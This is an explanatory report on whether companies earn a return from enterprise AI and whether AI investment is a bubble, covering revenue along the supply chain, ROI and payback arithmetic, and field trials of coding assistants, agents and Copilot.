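# Return on Investment from Enterprise AI and the Evidence for an AI Investment Bubble

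## What return on investment, customer value and a bubble mean

Enterprise AI is artificial intelligence that companies buy to do part of their work, such as writing code, answering customers' questions or reading contracts. Most of these products now rely on large language models, systems that generate text and code and can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Companies buy them hoping to earn more than they spend. Investors spend far more on the chips, the data centres and the firms that build the models, hoping that companies' spending will grow. The debate about an "AI bubble" is over whether investors have paid more than they will ever get back from customers' spending.

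Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together had more than $210 billion of it in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop the Claude and ChatGPT models, had combined revenue of about $27 billion in the same quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The difference between the two figures is not a loss, because some of the capital spending is unrelated to AI, the data centres serve many other customers, and they should earn money for years.

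### Where a customer's dollar goes

Suppose an insurance company pays for a program to read its claims. The firm that sells the program is an application seller, and it usually hasn't built its own AI model. Its program sends each claim to a model developer, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that trains models and sells access to them. The developer commonly bills by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word, so a 3,000-word claim file comes to roughly 4,000 tokens. The model runs in data centres that mostly belong to cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out computing. They fill those data centres with chips, chiefly from Nvidia. In the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, Nvidia took $75.2 billion of its $81.6 billion in revenue from data centres, according to *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026), a review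 of methods for diagnosing an AI bubble.

The split of the dollar varies by product, so this example is partly invented. Suppose the application seller keeps 60 cents for staff, sales costs and profit, and pays the developer 40 cents. The research firm Sacra calculates that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, or about 58 cents of computing for each dollar of sales. At that rate, about 23 cents of the insurer's dollar reach the owners of the data centres. They also have to pay for electricity, buildings and staff, so perhaps 10 cents go towards the chips.

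The chip maker, however, does not wait for those 10 cents. A cloud company buys its chips before it can rent them out, so Nvidia has its money whether or not the insurer ever renews its contract. Somebody has to cover the gap between the early spending and the later income, and at every step there is a different somebody:

| Step | What it sells | Who puts up the money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer | Its usual goods or services | Its own owners, out of its budget |
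| Application seller | A program for a particular job | Mostly venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, or shareholders |
| Model developer | Access to a model | Venture funds, cloud companies and, increasingly, the public |
| Cloud company | Rented computing | Shareholders and lenders, along with profits from its other businesses |
| Chip maker | Chips and networking equipment | Shareholders, along with profits from earlier sales |

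Two of these steps have been changing. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing US law requires before a company first sells shares to the public, proposed selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $62.5 billion before fees. The big technology companies now borrow more, issue shares and sign large data-centre deals on top of what they earn from advertising, shopping and software, as InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026) describes.

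The actual supply chain is also more complicated than the table shows. Many companies buy directly from a developer rather than through an application seller. Google designs chips, rents out computing, trains models and sells applications. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft each supply Anthropic with computing, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it. In circular financing, a supplier or investor funds a customer, which then spends the money with that supplier or its partners. The resulting sales are real, but they are weaker evidence of demand than an insurer's spending on AI to read claims.

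Adding up revenue along the chain overstates customer spending because it counts the same money more than once. In the example, the customer spends only one dollar, but the companies' sales total $1.73 ($1 for the application seller, 40 cents for the developer, 23 cents for the cloud company and 10 cents for the chip maker).

### The customer's return

Return on investment, or ROI, is the benefit minus the cost, divided by the cost, over a stated period. Say the insurer pays $1 million a year for the program and another $250,000 to train staff and check the output. It spends $2.5 million less on overtime and outside contractors. Its ROI for the year is (2.5 − 1.25) / 1.25, or 100%. The payback period is the time the benefits take to cover the cost. If the insurer pays everything at the start and the savings arrive evenly over the year, the payback period is six months.

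Both numbers depend on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the AI. Suppose the winter was mild, fewer pipes burst, and the insurer would have saved $1 million anyway. The program then accounts for only $1.5 million of the saving, and the ROI drops from 100% to 20%. The insurer can't tell from its bank account whether this happened, because the total saving is the same in both cases.

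The gain would also be hard to see in the company's overall profit. In several surveys, executives report AI's effect on EBIT, or earnings before interest and taxes. If the insurer's EBIT is $500 million, a net gain of $1.25 million is 0.25% of it. An executive could truthfully report that AI had no noticeable effect on EBIT even though the claims department got back twice what it spent.

Customer surplus is what a product is worth to a customer minus what the customer pays for it. The insurer pays $1 million a year for a program that is worth $2.25 million a year to it after $250,000 in other costs, so its surplus is $1.25 million. Suppliers don't record this surplus as revenue, so sales figures can understate how useful AI is. They can also overstate it if customers buy products that don't pay for themselves.

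### The supplier's profit

"Revenue" can mean recognised revenue or run-rate revenue. Recognised revenue is what a company books for a period under accounting rules. Run-rate revenue, also called annualised revenue, is sales from a recent short period, often a month, scaled up to a year. Annualising assumes that sales will continue at the same rate, and for a fast-growing company it gives a figure well above what the company has earned in any twelve months so far.

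Estimates of OpenAI's annual revenue in autumn 2026 vary widely with the method used. Multiplying its third-quarter revenue of $10 billion by four gives $40 billion a year. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put its annualised revenue in early October at $50 billion, although news outlets had reported $70 billion the month before. The higher figure came from an attempt to count sales as Anthropic does. When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company, Anthropic can record the whole $100 as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain such sales. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. Comparing the two companies' revenues, or adding them together as the $27 billion figure above does, therefore mixes two measures.

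Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for AI is mostly computing. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving tokens in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.28 billion. If that is the whole direct cost, the gross margin was about 85%. But Anthropic's total computing bill was $5.6 billion in the second quarter alone, as Forlini reports, because a developer also needs computing to create its next models. For this reason, Sacra cautions that the ratio of 1.72 does not establish a gross margin. Gross margin excludes the cost of research on the next model, and one of the main disagreements about these companies' prospects is whether that research is an optional investment or a necessary cost of staying in business.

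For the cloud companies, the difficulty is timing. Depreciation spreads an asset's cost over its assumed useful life. If a company buys $10 billion of chips and expects them to last five years, it charges $2 billion a year against its profits. If it assumes three years, the annual charge is $3.3 billion, and reported profit is $1.3 billion lower for the same chips. Free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital spending, falls by the full $10 billion in the year the company pays for the chips. A company that is building rapidly can therefore report healthy profits while spending more cash than it takes in.

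A vendor can increase its sales and still lose money. Dina (2026) reported that OpenAI's revenue reached $10bn in a quarter when its adjusted losses also widened.

### The investor's price

An investor buys a claim on future cash. The fundamental value of an asset is the value today of the cash it will pay its owners, discounted for time and risk. An investor who wants 10% a year should be willing to pay $100 today for $110 in a year's time, or for $121 in two. Wang and Chen set out the usual calculation for a company, which adds up the free cash flow (FCF) of each future year after discounting it at the required rate r:

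Value = FCF₁ / (1 + r) + FCF₂ / (1 + r)² + FCF₃ / (1 + r)³ + …

If the cash flow stays the same forever, the sum is FCF / r. If it grows forever at a rate g that is lower than r, the sum is FCF₁ / (r − g), and small changes in g can change it greatly. In November 2026, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, The Straits Times reported. With r at 10% and no growth, justifying that valuation would take $125 billion of free cash flow every year. Almost everyone expects some growth, so the dispute is about how fast the cash flow will grow, for how long, and how much of it competitors will take.

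A bubble is a price well above fundamental value that buyers accept because they expect to sell to someone else for more. A price that has risen quickly may be justified if the expected cash has risen as quickly. An investor who pays too much after honestly overestimating future profits has made a mistake, but isn't relying on a later buyer to pay more. This mistake is hard to distinguish from a bubble from outside because nobody can observe fundamental value. It is a forecast, so investors with different forecasts will disagree about whether there is a bubble.

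### Useful, profitable and overpriced

People often confuse three questions: whether AI is useful to customers, whether vendors can profit from it, and whether investors have paid too much. The insurer's application supplier shows how these can have different answers. Suppose it has 200 customers just like the insurer, annual revenue of $200 million and annual free cash flow of $20 million. A fund buys the whole company for $2 billion.

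The program is useful, since every customer earns 100% on it, and the seller is profitable. But if its cash flow stays at $20 million a year, the company is worth $200 million at a 10% discount rate, a tenth of what the fund paid. For the company to be worth $2 billion, its cash flow would have to grow by 9% a year forever, which would eventually make it larger than the economy it sells to. The fund's managers know this and do not mind, because they expect to float the company on the stock market for $3 billion next year, which makes this a bubble even though the product works as its buyers hoped.

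If a rival offers the same program at half the price and the seller matches it, the insurer's total cost falls to $750,000 and its ROI rises to 233%. The seller's revenue falls to $100 million and, unless it can cut its own costs, its $20 million of free cash flow becomes an outflow of $80 million. The same price cut that raises customers' returns causes the fund to lose most of its money. Wang and Chen argue more generally that if productivity gains go to customers instead of suppliers, the suppliers' valuations may overstate what shareholders will receive.

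Conversely, companies may buy AI because they fear falling behind, gain little from it, and still make their vendors rich until the contracts end. In this industry, that may be soon. Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to future computing, much of which it owes however little its customers use. Customer returns therefore matter to investors, but with a delay. In *Can enterprise AI pay for the boom?*, the technology analyst Vellante (2026) treats productive use by businesses as a key indicator because the danger of a collapse rises if the supply of computing catches up before that use can pay for it. Vellante also points to the personal computer and the internet, where productivity gains were slow to arrive and early returns on investment looked poor.

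### Which part of the chain each kind of evidence covers

No single kind of evidence covers every step from the use of AI to profit. An experiment that gives AI to some workers and withholds it from others shows what would have happened without AI, which almost no other evidence does, but it usually measures time or output on particular tasks, not the employer's profit. Surveys reach thousands of firms but record what executives believe about their returns. A case study can follow one deployment in detail from cost to benefit, but often the vendor or a satisfied customer chose to publish it. Company accounts and national statistics mix the effect of AI with everything else that happened that year.

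Measures taken further up the chain don't show how much customers benefit. Payment data show what companies spend and whether they keep spending, so a researcher can infer that buyers think the product is worthwhile, but not how much they gain. A developer's accounts show its revenue and costs, but not its customers' gains. Capital spending reflects what cloud companies expect and share prices reflect what investors expect, but neither measures the cash that would prove those expectations right.

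## How the return on one AI deployment is calculated

The insurer's savings were easy to count because it paid less for contractors and overtime. Most AI products save employees' time instead, and the employer keeps paying the same salaries. Whether the product pays for itself then depends on what employees do with that time, which is much harder to measure.

### Costs

The most visible cost is the licence, a fixed fee for each user. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Excel and Outlook, has a list price of $30 per user per month. At Microsoft's request, the research firm Forrester (2025) built a financial model of Copilot from a survey of 367 decision-makers and interviews at 12 customers, whose names Microsoft supplied. The model describes an imaginary company with 25,000 employees that gives Copilot to 10,000 of them over three years. Licences make up only a third of the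 company's costs for Copilot. Training makes up about 40%, because the company pays employees while they learn. The rest goes on integration and management, including connecting Copilot to other systems, cleaning up data and controlling who can see which files.

Other products charge by the token, so the bill depends on how much employees use them.

Employees also have to check AI output and correct its errors. Workday (2026), which sells personnel and finance software, reported that employees spend nearly 40% of the time AI saves them fixing and double-checking its work. According to ERP Today's *Workday Research Finds AI Productivity Gains Are Lost to Rework*, the survey covered 3,200 employees and business leaders, and only 14% of workers consistently had a net gain from using AI. These figures are respondents' own estimates, and Workday has a commercial interest in blaming "generic tools"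 because it sells specialised ones. Forrester's model has no line for checking, so its result holds only if the nine hours a month that each user saves are what remains after checking.

### Benefits

A deployment can save labour, increase output, improve quality, bring in new sales or replace other software. Replacing software is the simplest benefit to value because the company saves a known amount once the old contract ends. Better quality is worth whatever the company no longer spends on refunds, complaints and repeated work, but few of those savings can be calculated from invoices.

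Only the profit on new sales should count as a benefit. In Forrester's model, Copilot brings in $38.6 million of extra revenue in the first year, but at a profit margin of 7.8% the benefit is only $3 million. If salespeople use the hours that AI saves them to win customers, the company can count either those hours or the profit on the new sales, because counting both would count the same benefit twice. Forrester avoids this by leaving sales, marketing and customer service staff out of its estimate of time saved.

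### A worked example

Suppose a company gives an AI assistant to 500 employees. Each saves two hours a week for 46 working weeks, and an hour of their time costs the company $50. The saved time is worth:

500 × 2 × 46 × $50 = $2.3 million a year

Running costs are $360,000 a year, made up of $180,000 for licences at $30 a month each, $100,000 for tokens and $80,000 for support. Setup costs another $300,000, of which $250,000 is for ten hours' training for each employee and the rest is for integration and data preparation.

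The capture share is the fraction of the saved time that becomes extra output or lower cost for the employer. The benefit is the capture share multiplied by $2.3 million. ROI is still (benefit − cost) / cost, and the formulas for the payback period and net present value (NPV) are:

Payback period = set-up cost / (monthly benefit − monthly running cost)

Net present value = −set-up cost + N₁ / (1 + r) + N₂ / (1 + r)² + N₃ / (1 + r)³

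N is each year's benefit minus its running costs, and r is again the required yearly return. NPV applies an investor's method of valuing a company to a single project. A positive NPV means that the project earns more than the required return. With r at 10%, the results are:

| Capture share | Yearly benefit | First-year ROI | Payback period | Three-year NPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | $2.3 million | 248% | 2 months | $4.5 million |
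| 50% | $1.15 million | 74% | 5 months | $1.7 million |
| 25% | $575,000 | −13% | 17 months | $0.2 million |

To break even in the first year, the company must capture about 29% of the saved time (660,000 / 2,300,000). In later years, when there are no set-up costs, 16% is enough. At a capture share of 25%, the project loses money in its first year but has a positive NPV over three years, so two managers could reach opposite decisions by choosing different periods. The three-year result holds only if employees are still using the product in the third year at about the same cost.

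Time spent checking and correcting the AI's output can also reduce ROI substantially. If the two hours saved don't account for corrections, and corrections take up 40% of that time, each employee saves 1.2 hours. At a capture share of 50%, first-year ROI then falls from 74% to about 5%.

### How much of the saved time an employer captures

Together, the 500 employees save 1,000 hours a week, the equivalent of 25 full-time jobs. But each person saves only 24 minutes a day, so the company can't simply cut 25 jobs. It could reorganise the work and leave some vacancies unfilled, or bring in-house some work it used to buy from contractors. It could also produce more in departments that have more work worth doing, such as a claims department with a backlog, but not in payroll once everyone has been paid.

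Forrester calls the capture share the "productivity recapture rate" and sets it at 50%, which is its standard assumption rather than a figure drawn from Copilot's customers. Its headline ROI is 116% over three years, but a 25% recapture rate would cut that to about 57%.

Surveys conflict on what workers do with the time AI saves them. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, analysed responses from about 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024. Among AI chatbot users, 85% said they moved the time they saved to other job tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in mid-2025 and concluded that users took their savings mainly as leisure on the job. Users reported that AI cut their working time by 3.8%, but the correlation between the time they saved and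 the change in their output was 0.008.

Neither result measures a capture share. The Danish workers' other tasks may have been worth less to their employers than the time spent on them. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no measurable change in the wage bills of workplaces that encouraged chatbots, so any gain to those employers had to come through output or quality, which the study did not measure in their accounts. In the Korean study, people who saved more time did not report producing more, but average output could still have risen, and errors in workers' estimates would pull the correlation towards zero. On this evidence, 25% and 50% are both reasonable capture shares to try in a spreadsheet. In the worked example, the deployment makes a first-year profit at 50% and a loss at 25%.

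### Where the calculation breaks

The estimate of time saved may also be wrong, because a company that didn't time the work before it introduced AI has no baseline and has to ask employees how much time they think they save. In one British government pilot, the Department for Business and Trade had 1,000 Copilot licences, gave about 70% of them to volunteers, and evaluated the results without a counterfactual. Most users saved time, but the evaluators found no evidence that this had improved productivity, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025).

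Benefits are also hard to divide between projects. Companies often introduce AI while reorganising teams or replacing old systems. An energy executive interviewed for Deloitte's *AI ROI* could give only a "ballpark estimate" because the gains from AI were mixed up with those from other initiatives. If a new claims process saves $1 million, the AI team and the reorganisation team may each report the whole amount. Sometimes there is no correct way to split the saving, because neither change would have worked without the other.

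AI costs can rise when a deployment succeeds, because employees who find a coding assistant useful give it more work, and under token pricing each extra task adds to the bill. Flat-rate subscriptions and capped pilots had hidden these costs, according to 赵 in *企业AI账单失控*, a Chinese report on companies' AI bills. Uber used up its annual AI budget within months and then capped each employee's token spending at $1,500 a month, according to Landymore (2026) in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*. To cover $1,500 a month, an employee who costs $50 an hour would have to save almost eight hours a week and use all of that time productively. The businesses that use AI most heavily spend about $7,500 per employee a month, and the same employee would have to save 39 hours a week to cover that. Spending on that scale makes sense only if AI produces work that those employees could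 not have done themselves, so hours saved are the wrong measure of its benefit. Murphy (2026), in *AI will get cheaper. Enterprise AI bills probably won't*, expects companies' bills to stay high even as AI gets cheaper.

In the worked example, a fivefold increase in token use would raise running costs from $360,000 to $760,000. If employees saved no more time than before, the capture share needed to break even after the first year would rise from 16% to 33%.

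Finally, an average over several projects can leave out the failures. A company might start ten projects like the one in the example, abandon six after paying their set-up costs, and earn a 74% return in the first year on each of the other four. The ten projects would together cost $4.44 million and bring in $4.6 million, an ROI of about 4%. A report covering only the company's "live deployments" would still show 74%.

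### What a comparison group can repair

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gave Copilot to 3,549 staff in a trial from October 2024 to March 2025. The trial had no baseline, but DWP also surveyed 2,535 employees without a licence, and its economists adjusted for differences in age, grade, job and enthusiasm for AI. DWP (2026) estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day, or about 1.6 hours a week, not far below the two hours in the worked example. An earlier trial across 12 departments, which had no comparison group, reported 26 minutes a day. The two trials covered different staff, so the comparison group may not explain the difference. DWP's licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, all the time savings were self-reported, and its economists acknowledge that their adjustments may not have removed all the bias.

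A company can estimate the return better if it plans ahead. The UK Government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* recommends recording how the existing process works before deploying AI, and suggests choosing at random who gets access first. Most companies introduce software in stages anyway, so randomizing the order needn't delay the project much.

Suppose that 250 claims handlers, chosen at random, get the assistant in January and another 250 get it in July. In December, both groups settle 40 claims per person a week. By June, the first group settles 46 and the second 43, perhaps because the claims became simpler or because a new manager arrived. A before-and-after comparison would credit AI with six extra claims a week. The difference-in-differences method subtracts the change in the group that is still waiting:

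(46 − 40) − (43 − 40) = 3 claims a week

This method supplies a counterfactual and replaces employees' guesses with a count of finished work. It also makes the capture share less important, because saved time that employees don't spend working adds nothing to the count. The company still has to check that the extra claims are settled correctly and decide what they are worth. If the first group gets a new claims process along with the assistant, the calculation measures the effect of both. The comparison ends in July, when everyone has the assistant, so it can't show whether the gain lasts. It also doesn't correct an average return that leaves out abandoned projects.

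### Which measures companies choose

For a time, some companies did not measure benefits. PYMNTS's *Finance Teams Are Done Flying Blind on AI Costs* (2026) describes two years in which companies pushed employees towards bigger models and heavier use and treated consumption as a success. Landymore reports that Amazon ranked employees by how many tokens they used and that Meta considered AI use in performance reviews. Token counts measure a cost rather than a benefit. Both companies have since dropped their leaderboards.

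Companies appear to be moving towards financial measures of AI's return. Futurum's *Enterprise AI ROI Shifts as Agentic Priorities Surge* (2026), a survey of 830 IT decision-makers, found that the share naming productivity as their main measure fell from 23.8% to 18.0%, while the share naming direct financial impact nearly doubled to 21.7%. Some of that increase could come from a change in the questionnaire, which replaced a single financial answer, "overall financial performance", with two, revenue growth and profitability. Another 19.2% chose efficiency, so productivity and efficiency together still accounted for 37.2% of answers, far more than the financial measures.

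In a second survey by Futurum, published in March 2026, the share of respondents who gave workflow efficiency as a main reason for using generative AI in data work fell six points. This comparison is even weaker, because only generative AI users were asked that question in the earlier survey, while everyone was asked it in the later one.

Calculating a financial measure is also harder than naming one. Forrester's *Three Questions That Will Define AI In 2026* describes a 2025 survey of more than 1,400 AI decision-makers, in which fewer than a third linked AI's contribution to their company's profit and loss. The term ROI can itself cause confusion. One of Deloitte's interviewees described "a 100% ROI" on projects that returned two to three euros a year for every euro invested, which is an ROI of between 100% and 200% by the usual formula.

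### The value of being able to continue

A company that requires every pilot to make a profit will reject some that are worth running, because a pilot also gives the company the chance to learn something and then decide whether to expand. Economists call this chance a real option.

Suppose a pilot would lose $100,000 but reveal whether a full rollout would gain $1 million (a 30% chance) or lose $1 million (a 70% chance). If the company commits to the rollout in advance, its expected loss is $500,000 (−0.1 + 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1, in millions). If it goes ahead only after a good result, its expected gain is $200,000 (−0.1 + 0.3 × 1). *Falling Forward* (1999), an article on failure among entrepreneurs, makes the general case for pursuing very uncertain opportunities but investing in them only if conditions turn out to be favourable.

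Forrester and Deloitte both think companies judge the return on AI too strictly. In Forrester's survey, nearly half of decision-makers expected AI to pay for itself within a year, and only 14% committed to three-year horizons. Forrester argues that this impatience damages strategic investments, since reorganising a company takes time. Deloitte calls traditional ROI models too narrow because some returns are neither immediate nor financial. Both firms sell advice to companies adopting AI, so they benefit when those companies are patient. But new technologies have often taken years to raise productivity, and requiring payback within a year would have ruled out some good investments in them.

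The $200,000 depends entirely on the company's willingness to stop. Adner and Levinthal (2004) argue in *What Is Not a Real Option* that companies find this difficult because of the "impossibility of proving failure". A failed pilot proves only that the product did not work in that department, in that time and on that budget, so its manager can always propose another department or another year. With AI, the manager can also propose waiting for the next model, and may well be right. If the company continues after every bad result, it is back to the plan that loses $500,000, even though its spreadsheet still includes the value of the option to stop.

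Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to decide in advance what a project must achieve, and by when, for the company to continue it. The managers of the claims pilot could agree in December to stop in June unless the assistant adds at least two claims per person a week. But a company with strict rules will sometimes abandon a project just as it has discovered a better use for the technology. Critics treated this as a matter of better management. Adner and Levinthal replied in *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004) that the trade-off is real, because the rules that let a company stop on time also limit what it can do with unexpected discoveries.

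## Experiments on workers who use AI

Employees who choose to use AI may already be faster than their colleagues, or have more work that suits it. If they get more done, a survey can't establish that AI is the reason, however many people answer it. Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who gets the tool. Workers with and without it are then alike on average in every other way, so any difference in output that is too large to be luck must come from AI.

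Researchers usually report the uncertainty due to chance as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true effect in about 95 of every 100 trials. If the range includes zero, researchers can't conclude from the trial that AI made a difference.

Many companies introduce AI in stages without randomising the order. Comparing early users with those still waiting then shows the effect of AI only if both groups would have changed in the same way without it. That would not be true if a firm bought AI just as it started a big project.

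### Coding agents

The first coding assistants suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed, whereas coding agents complete whole tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records through March 2026 to study 718 firms that adopted these tools at different times. After a firm adopted agents, its engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests (proposed changes that a colleague usually reviews).

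However, the estimated increase in the number of tasks the firms completed was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the data rule out an increase above 12%. Chen and Stratton found no sign that the tasks had become longer. They attribute the shortfall to code review, because reviewers took more time, wrote more comments and sent more work back. Review times rose by 49%, according to a French press report on the study, *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*. The firms didn't noticeably cut staff, and the data rule out a fall in total employment of more than 2.9%.

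*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found the same pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted AI with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, produced 17 times as many lines of code. But their commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, and their releases of finished software rose by only 30%.

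Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production needs both the output of the previous stage and human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. At any value below 1, even unlimited AI-written code would raise output only by a limited amount unless people also reviewed and released it faster. Developers in this study chose when to adopt AI, and some may have done so because they expected to be busy. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes it less likely that this choice explains the results. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for internal use.

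A randomised trial outside software also found that people given an AI tool started more work but did not finish more. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that the company gave 400 social scientists two months of access to Claude Code, its coding agent. Over six months, they began 14% more empirical projects than a control group but did not submit or post more papers, though six months is a short time to write one. Of those given Claude Code, 42% used AI for analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. The trial therefore measures the effect of offering the agent, which is probably smaller than the effect of using it.

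### Agents that deal with customers

In August 2024, Alibaba tested an AI customer service agent on its shopping site Taobao. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, report that the company randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise the agent and 345 to work without it. The average length of all chats fell by 3.2% (p < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand trials). Customer ratings and repeat contacts about the same problem did not change significantly.

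Only 5.8% of chats were standard enough for the agent to attempt. In those, the average length fell by 16.8%, but ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The supervisors used some of the time they gained to pay more attention to their other customers, whose ratings rose by 0.09 points. Wang and colleagues also matched each chat the agent attempted with a similar one that a person handled throughout:

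| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Change in length | Change in rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 |
| Software detected a problem beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | +19.1% | Not significant |
| A worker chose to step in | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 |
| Software detected an upset customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 |

The agent saved time only when it finished a chat without human help, and almost two-thirds of its chats needed a person. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so a current agent should need less help. Late handovers may remain a problem for longer, because workers who took over when the customer was already upset wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions.

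A newer trial, *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), measured sales directly. Between May and September 2026, it randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to see no agent, a sales agent called Javo, or an agent built on a general-purpose model. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent (95% interval 5.1% to 14.9%). This average includes visitors who never opened the chat. On 20 sites with human sales chat, 11.26% of people who chatted with Javo bought or booked, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a human, and a Javo conversation cost 1.8% as much. Tannenbaum's company sells Javo, and the sites agreed to take part, so an independent trial on other sites might find a smaller gain.

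### What trials of earlier assistants found

For years, the best-known finding on AI and productivity was that programmers worked 55% faster with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant separate from Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, traces the figure to one exercise in which GitHub's own researchers had 95 developers build a simple web server.

Later trials in real workplaces found a smaller gain. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company. Among 4,867 developers, those with an AI assistant that suggested code completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%.

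The economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support workers as their employer introduced, in stages, an assistant that suggested replies. The assistant raised average productivity by 14% to 15%, and novices' productivity by 34%, according to the summary in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026). Alibaba later ran a randomised trial of a similar assistant with 5,940 first-year workers, described in *Generative AI in Action* (2026). The assistant made them faster and improved their ratings, but customers were no less likely to come back with the same problem.

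The main randomised evidence on Microsoft 365 Copilot is a six-month trial with 7,137 workers at 66 firms, which Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues report in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft. About 80% of the workers who received Copilot used it, and in the second half of the trial these users spent two fewer hours a week on email. An earlier version of the study put this saving at three hours. Users also worked less outside regular hours, but the researchers detected no change in the number or mix of tasks that workers did.

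If the workers who ignored Copilot gained nothing, the average saving is 1.6 hours a week per licence. This matches the Department for Work and Pensions' self-reported estimate, although that estimate covers all tasks. The UK government's Copilot evaluations add little to this evidence because none randomised access, but the Department for Business and Trade did not find a productivity gain, which is consistent with the unchanged workloads in the trial.

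### Programmers' estimates of their own speed

METR, a research organisation that studies what AI systems can do, has run two trials with experienced open-source developers (METR, 2026). In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%).

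*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards still believed, wrongly, that it had made them 20% faster. They had worked both with and without AI during the trial, so a lack of experience can't explain the error. To estimate time saved, people must compare how long a task took with how long it would have taken without AI, which nobody observes. Generating code also takes less effort than writing it, so developers may have mistaken easier work for faster work.

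Estimates of time saved can easily leave out the extra work AI creates. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' spending on AI, 18% of respondents mentioned the time spent checking AI output, which sometimes exceeded the time saved. The survey's question about hours saved didn't include time spent on colleagues' AI-generated work, so an hour spent reviewing a colleague's code would not reduce that colleague's reported saving.

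Companies cannot use the size of METR's gap to correct their own surveys, because it comes from 16 people using tools from early 2025. METR's second trial, which began in August 2025, suggests that the slowdown has since disappeared. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the original developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

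METR regards even these results as unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Some developers also ran agents while working on something else, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

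### Why the effects differ

Some tasks suit AI much better than others. A small web server is a self-contained job with a clear specification, whereas METR's developers were changing software they already knew well. AI can also make results worse. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes an experiment in which management consultants who used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities were 19% less likely to reach a correct answer.

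Novices have more to gain from an AI assistant than experts because it can give them knowledge that experts already have. When the assistant in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study went offline, workers who had used it still handled chats faster than before they had it, which suggests that they had learned from it. In Alibaba's trial of an AI assistant, the quality of top performers' work could fall.

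This pattern may reverse with agents, since the user has to specify the work and judge the result. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial designed to test this at an Indian IT company. The researchers predicted that people who know more about coding would gain more from AI. They randomly assigned 6,806 employees to no AI, a weaker set of models or a stronger one, except that employees without coding skills always got AI. The trial took place in August 2026, but its public registration contains no results.

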